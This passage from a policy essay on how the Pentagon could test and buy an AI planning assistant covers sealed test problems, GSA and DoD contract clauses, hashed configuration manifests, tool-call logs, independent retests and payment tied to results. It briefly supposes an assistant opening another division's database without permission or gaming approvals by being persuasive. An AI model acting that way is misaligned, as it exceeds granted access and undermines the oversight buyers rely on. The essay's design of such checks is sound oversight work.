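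Sealed problems are no longer secret once the assistant reads them on the seller's computers. A new civilian contract rule offers some protection. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, put a clause for language-model systems into effect on 19 October 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause forbids contractors to train or improve models with government data unless the contract authorises it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists agentic systems among the products covered. The clause applies to purchases through GSA, so the Pentagon's own contracts would need a similar term. Even then, the division could not easily check whether the seller obeyed. It is safer to run the acceptance test on government machines or, if the model runs only on the seller's machines, to use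 each set of problems only once.

BSA, which represents software companies, objects to secret tests. In comments on a draft AI contract clause, it asked for "widely available evaluation methods" in place of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". The objection is partly fair, because a seller cannot prepare for a requirement it has not been told about. But the division can publish the claim, the scoring rules and the practice set, and keep only the remaining problems secret. After each test, it can give the seller the used problems and let the seller challenge wrong answers before a panel of planners who do not know which company is complaining.

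GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes an earlier draft of GSA's AI clause that let the government run automated assessments at any time with its own benchmarks. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that under the final clause the government may still run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend the model's use at any time. This right to test covers automated assessments, which would not include an exercise with staff officers.

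### Is the product better than the alternatives?

An assistant can meet the 99 per cent claim and still not be worth buying. The division should give the same problems to a staff working without it. If the staff's plans succeed 96 per cent of the time, testers need about 330 problems per side for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 20 minutes a problem, that is 110 hours of planning, which several teams could share. If the staff also reach 99 per cent, the assistant may still save time, but the contract should then specify time saved instead of accuracy.

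The second comparison is with a cheaper open model in the same scaffold. Suppose the open model succeeds 98.5 per cent of the time, half a percentage point less than the seller's product. At 20 proposals a day, the more expensive product would prevent one bad proposal every ten days. The division can decide what that is worth, but it would need about 6,100 problems for each product to establish such a small difference reliably. If the division cannot write that many, it can't tell whether the difference is real, and it should take the cheaper model unless the other has another advantage.

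### The product tested and the product delivered

A seller may test one configuration and deliver another without meaning to deceive. For example, engineers might give the model more time to reason during the test than the division could allow in daily use. ARC Prize's tests showed that such a change can alter a score enough to decide whether the assistant passes.

A *configuration manifest* lists everything in the tested configuration. For each file, the seller adds a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. On delivery, the division recalculates the hashes and compares its list with the seller's. Here is an invented comparison.

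| Item | In the test | On delivery | What the division does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version of 3 March | Version of 3 March | Accepts it |
| Main prompt | Code ends in 7f2a | Code ends in c91d | Asks what changed and repeats the test |
| Tools | Four feeds | Four feeds and a map service | Tests the new connection |
| Permissions | Sends after approval | Sends after approval | Tries to send without approval, to check the block |
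| Reasoning setting | Maximum | Medium | Has the seller restore it, or repeats the test |

If the model runs on the seller's machines, the division cannot hash it. Instead, the seller can sign a statement that the version has not changed, and the division can run a fixed set of problems every week to see whether the answers change. These problems don't have to stay secret, because they are used to detect changes rather than measure ability.

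The division also needs complete logs. Each entry should record the time, what the scaffold sent to the model, what the model returned, which tool it called and with which settings, what the tool returned, and what the officer did. The databases should keep their own record of who read them. If the seller's log shows 40 requests and the databases recorded 43, someone has to explain the difference.

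With such logs, testers can replay a run in two ways. They can reapply the scoring rules to the recorded steps, which should always give the same result and shows whether the seller scored the run correctly. Or they can rerun the assistant with the recorded reports and feeds. The new proposals will not all match the originals, because the model's answers vary, but the success rate should be about the same. If the seller reported 99 per cent and the division gets 90 on the same recorded problems, the division has good grounds to withhold acceptance.

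The GSA clause requires less than this. According to MeriTalk, a system that retrieves information or works in agentic steps must summarise the steps it records, both on screen, if it has one, and through a software interface with an audit trail. The clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. A military contract should require a record of every tool call, because a summary might list "checked fuel data" when the assistant had opened a neighbouring division's database without permission.

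The contract should also settle who owns the logs. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the clause excludes logs and metadata from the "data outputs" that count as government data. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), when a contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data and any model weights fine-tuned for the government, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects secrets, but it could also destroy the evidence needed to investigate a bad order months later. The officer should therefore require the seller to hand over a copy before deleting anything.

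### Who repeats the test

A second team should repeat the test with the same manifest and a fresh sealed set. Suppose the first team finds no failures in 299 runs and the second finds six. If both teams were equally likely to see a failure, one team would see all six only about once in 32 times. Before accepting the assistant, the division should look for a difference between the tests, such as a setting missing from the manifest.

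Few organisations have the skill to do this, and some of those also sell AI. One is Scale AI, the Pentagon's partner in its benchmarking pilot. The fellow of the Federation of American Scientists reports that the company is also developing AI for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe, with Anduril, Microsoft and the Pentagon's AI office. A company in this position could benefit from tasks that suit its own or its partners' products, and from harsh results for rivals. It would also know the sealed problems. This does not show that Scale AI's benchmarks favour anyone.

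A ban on testers who sell AI would leave even fewer people to do the work, and the Pentagon's central test office has already lost many of its staff. Narrower rules would remove most of the danger. An assessor should not test its own products, its partners' or a direct competitor's. It should disclose who pays it, and its fee should not depend on the result. People who have seen the sealed problems should not work on competing products until the division has retired those problems. The assessor should also give the government all its logs, and the government should repeat a random part of the test. If the assessor has misreported 10 per cent of the results on 300 problems and the government repeats 30 of them, there is a 96 per cent chance that those 30 include at least one misreported result.

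The buyer can have a conflict of interest too. A programme office that has promised to deliver an AI assistant by the summer will not want a second test team to find failures, so the office should not be able to choose that team or end its work.

### Prototype competitions and payment

The Pentagon already buys some technology in stages. The Defense Innovation Unit publishes a problem, picks companies to build prototypes and can then give a successful company a production contract. It can do this without a new competition if the company won its prototype award competitively. According to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), the unit made 450 prototype awards in fiscal years 2016 to 2023 and reported that 51 per cent of completed prototypes went into production.

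So a prototype award is far from a guaranteed sale, which gives companies a reason to perform well. But the figure does not show how well the products worked, because some good prototypes may have failed to find a budget and some weak ones may have found an enthusiastic buyer. GAO also found that the unit had not set performance goals or measures for its newer aim of meeting the Pentagon's most critical needs. For the reassignment assistant, the important decision is what makes a prototype "successful". The division should write the full claim into the prototype agreement before any company has a result to defend.

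The Pentagon published common test standards for counter-drone equipment earlier in 2026, so testers at Falcon Peak, a month-long exercise in September, measured every seller's product in the same way (Vincent, 2026, *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak*). After the exercise, Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said that it would buy some of the equipment because "that was the contract we made with industry". He expected to decide within days.

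This comes close to payment for results, though a radar is easier to test than a planner because testers can check its readings against a drone's actual distance. The task force also uses AI agents to search the results. Ross described asking them to rank the affordable radars tested in the last ten years. Most of those tests predate the common standards, so such a ranking could mix results that are not comparable. Ross warned that the tool is only as good as its data, and a buyer should check an agent's ranking of bidders against the original results.

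For the assistant, the division could pay 20 per cent of the price when the delivered product matches the manifest and another 30 per cent when it passes the sealed test. It would pay the remaining half in monthly instalments, as long as the assistant kept passing its retests. It should not tie payment to how many proposals officers approve, because the seller would then profit from an assistant that is persuasive or that proposes only easy moves. The seller gains little from either trait if payment depends on the sealed test and missing proposals count as failures.

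### The "truth-seeking" memo

In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers a new requirement for language models, which illustrates the gap between stating a requirement and testing for it. It began with a July 2025 presidential order requiring federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

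On 20 October John Tenaglia, who directs Pentagon contracting policy, sent guidance on this to the services. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory but that each organisation may adapt the wording to the risk. Tenaglia supplied three templates, covering which documents to request, the instructions to bidders and the contract. The Pentagon must obtain "sufficient information" from the contractor to judge whether a model complies. *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* (MeriTalk) reports that a contractor has 15 business days to answer a written notice about an output that may break the rules. The guidance also covers subcontractors and makes compliance a material requirement of the contract, so the Pentagon can act if a seller refuses to correct a violation.

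In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office requires agencies to ask in every purchase for the rules on acceptable use, the developer's summary of the model, materials that help users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for the methods and results of the seller's own bias tests, and for its scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. The document sets no pass mark or minimum number of runs, and does not require the government to run its own tests.

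A seller could therefore satisfy a buyer with documents and its results on problems it chose itself. The procedure for bad outputs does not fill the gap, because it deals with one answer at a time and does not measure how often a model is right. A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time will still produce a thousand wrong answers in a million, while users may send no notices about a model that is right 90 per cent of the time if they do not spot its mistakes.

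The part of the requirement about acknowledging uncertainty would be easy to test. Testers could give the assistant 299 problems with contradictory fuel figures and 299 with consistent ones. It would have to point out the contradiction in each of the first group and make an ordinary proposal for each of the second. Without the second group, an assistant that always claimed to be uncertain would pass. Objectivity would be harder to test, because testers would first have to agree on what an objective plan is.

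Critics have objected to the breadth of these rules. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the Pentagon's guidance unevenly and that it could deter smaller companies. In August four civil-society groups, including EPIC (2026), called similar requirements in a GSA draft ill-defined. Will reports that GSA then replaced them with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. GSA's requirement is weaker than the Pentagon's, but GSA has an explicit right to test.

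The rules may not cover the reassignment assistant, because Vought exempts national security systems, which by law include systems for the command and control of military forces. He only encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems. His memo also lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

### Hosted models, secrets and internals

Sellers have practical reasons to resist some of these checks. The company that sells the assistant often does not make the model inside it, and may learn that the developer has changed or withdrawn the model only when everyone else does. Legal 500 points out that under the GSA clause such sellers can be responsible even if they do not control the model. They must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. If the developer withdraws one, they must report it within five business days of the developer's announcement.

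Will gives a deadline of seven calendar days for reporting changes that materially reduce safety, performance or truthfulness. A division that receives 20 proposals a day could get 140 from a worse assistant before it was told about the change. The seller might also not notice that the change had made the assistant worse.

Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* describes President Trump's June 2026 order to use contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify national security systems. Such clauses fit badly with automatic updates, but the Pentagon could still get the newest models within 30 days of their release, as it wants. The seller could deliver the new model promptly, and the division could decide when to switch. With the sealed problems and the harness ready, the 299 runs would take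 days rather than months.

Sellers can more reasonably object to showing the government their prompts or scaffold code on the grounds that these are trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation duties. Vought likewise advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A manifest need not reveal any of this. The seller can show only the hashes and deposit a sealed copy of the files with a neutral party, who opens it if the two sides disagree about what changed.

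The government also has secrets, so a seller without security clearance cannot see the classified problems its assistant failed. The seller may then be unable to fix the fault or contest the result. Planners could write an unclassified version of each problem for the seller, with invented units and a different map but the same shortages and the same conflict between reports. If the assistant fails the original but solves the unclassified version, that version lacks whatever caused the failure, and an engineer with clearance will have to examine the original.

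Access to the inside of the model would help less than some buyers might expect. Richard and colleagues point out that even developers cannot interpret the inner workings of their most advanced models, so evaluation mostly depends on observing how the models respond to selected inputs. The division could not tell from the weights whether the assistant protects the reserve, but it could use them to keep an exact copy of the tested version and check it against the manifest. That is a good reason to prefer a model the division can run itself.

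### Terms for the contract

Most of these checks have to be in the contract, because a seller has little reason to agree to them after the sale. For the reassignment assistant, reasonable terms would be:

- **Access.** The division and any assessor it appoints may test the delivered configuration at any time. They receive a log of every tool call, and may keep the logs after the contract ends.
- **Notice of change.** The seller gives 30 days' notice of any change to the manifest, and the old version stays in use until the division accepts the new one. In an emergency, such as a security hole, the seller may act at once if it tells the division the same day, and the assistant only advises until it has passed a retest.
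- **Retesting.** The seller pays for retests after its own changes, and the division pays for those after changes it has ordered. The seller gets one retake with fresh problems. If it fails that too, the division can return to the old version or end the contract without a penalty.

A large technology company may refuse such terms if the buyer is a single division. The GSA clause overrides sellers' standard commercial terms, which suggests that a big buyer can insist, so the Pentagon would do better to negotiate once for all its headquarters. Small companies could struggle to pay for retests. The government could pay for their first acceptance test, which would cost little compared with losing a good product.

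Armed forces and other agencies already use some of the checks, though rarely for military agents.

| Check | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Problems hidden from the developer | In use: a Pentagon manual requires them for supervised learning. Only proposed for agents |
| Shared benchmarks developed with a company | Piloted since 2024 with Scale AI |
| Comparison with staff and with an open model | Proposed: the agencies behind MYSTIC DEPOT have asked industry for both |
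| Notice when a model changes | In use in GSA contracts |
| Full manifest matched to the delivered product | Proposed |
| Logs of an agent's steps | In use in GSA contracts, but only as a summary |
| Replay as evidence in a dispute | Proposed |
| Tests by people independent of the seller | In use for military equipment in general. No public results for a planning agent |
| Purchase after a common test | In use for counter-drone equipment |
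| Monthly payment that depends on retests | Proposed |

The Pentagon could find out whether the checks are worth their cost by tracking perhaps thirty purchases of agents. For each one, it would record the seller's advertised success rate, the result on the sealed problems, and the success rate in the first three months of use, which planners would judge from a random sample. If the sealed results were much closer to the rate in use than the sellers' figures were, the Pentagon should make sealed tests a condition of purchase. If they were no closer, planners would have to find out what the sealed problems had left out, and until then a division would have to rely more on trials with its own reports. The sellers' figures might also be accurate for some kinds of agent, and the Pentagon could skip the checks for those.
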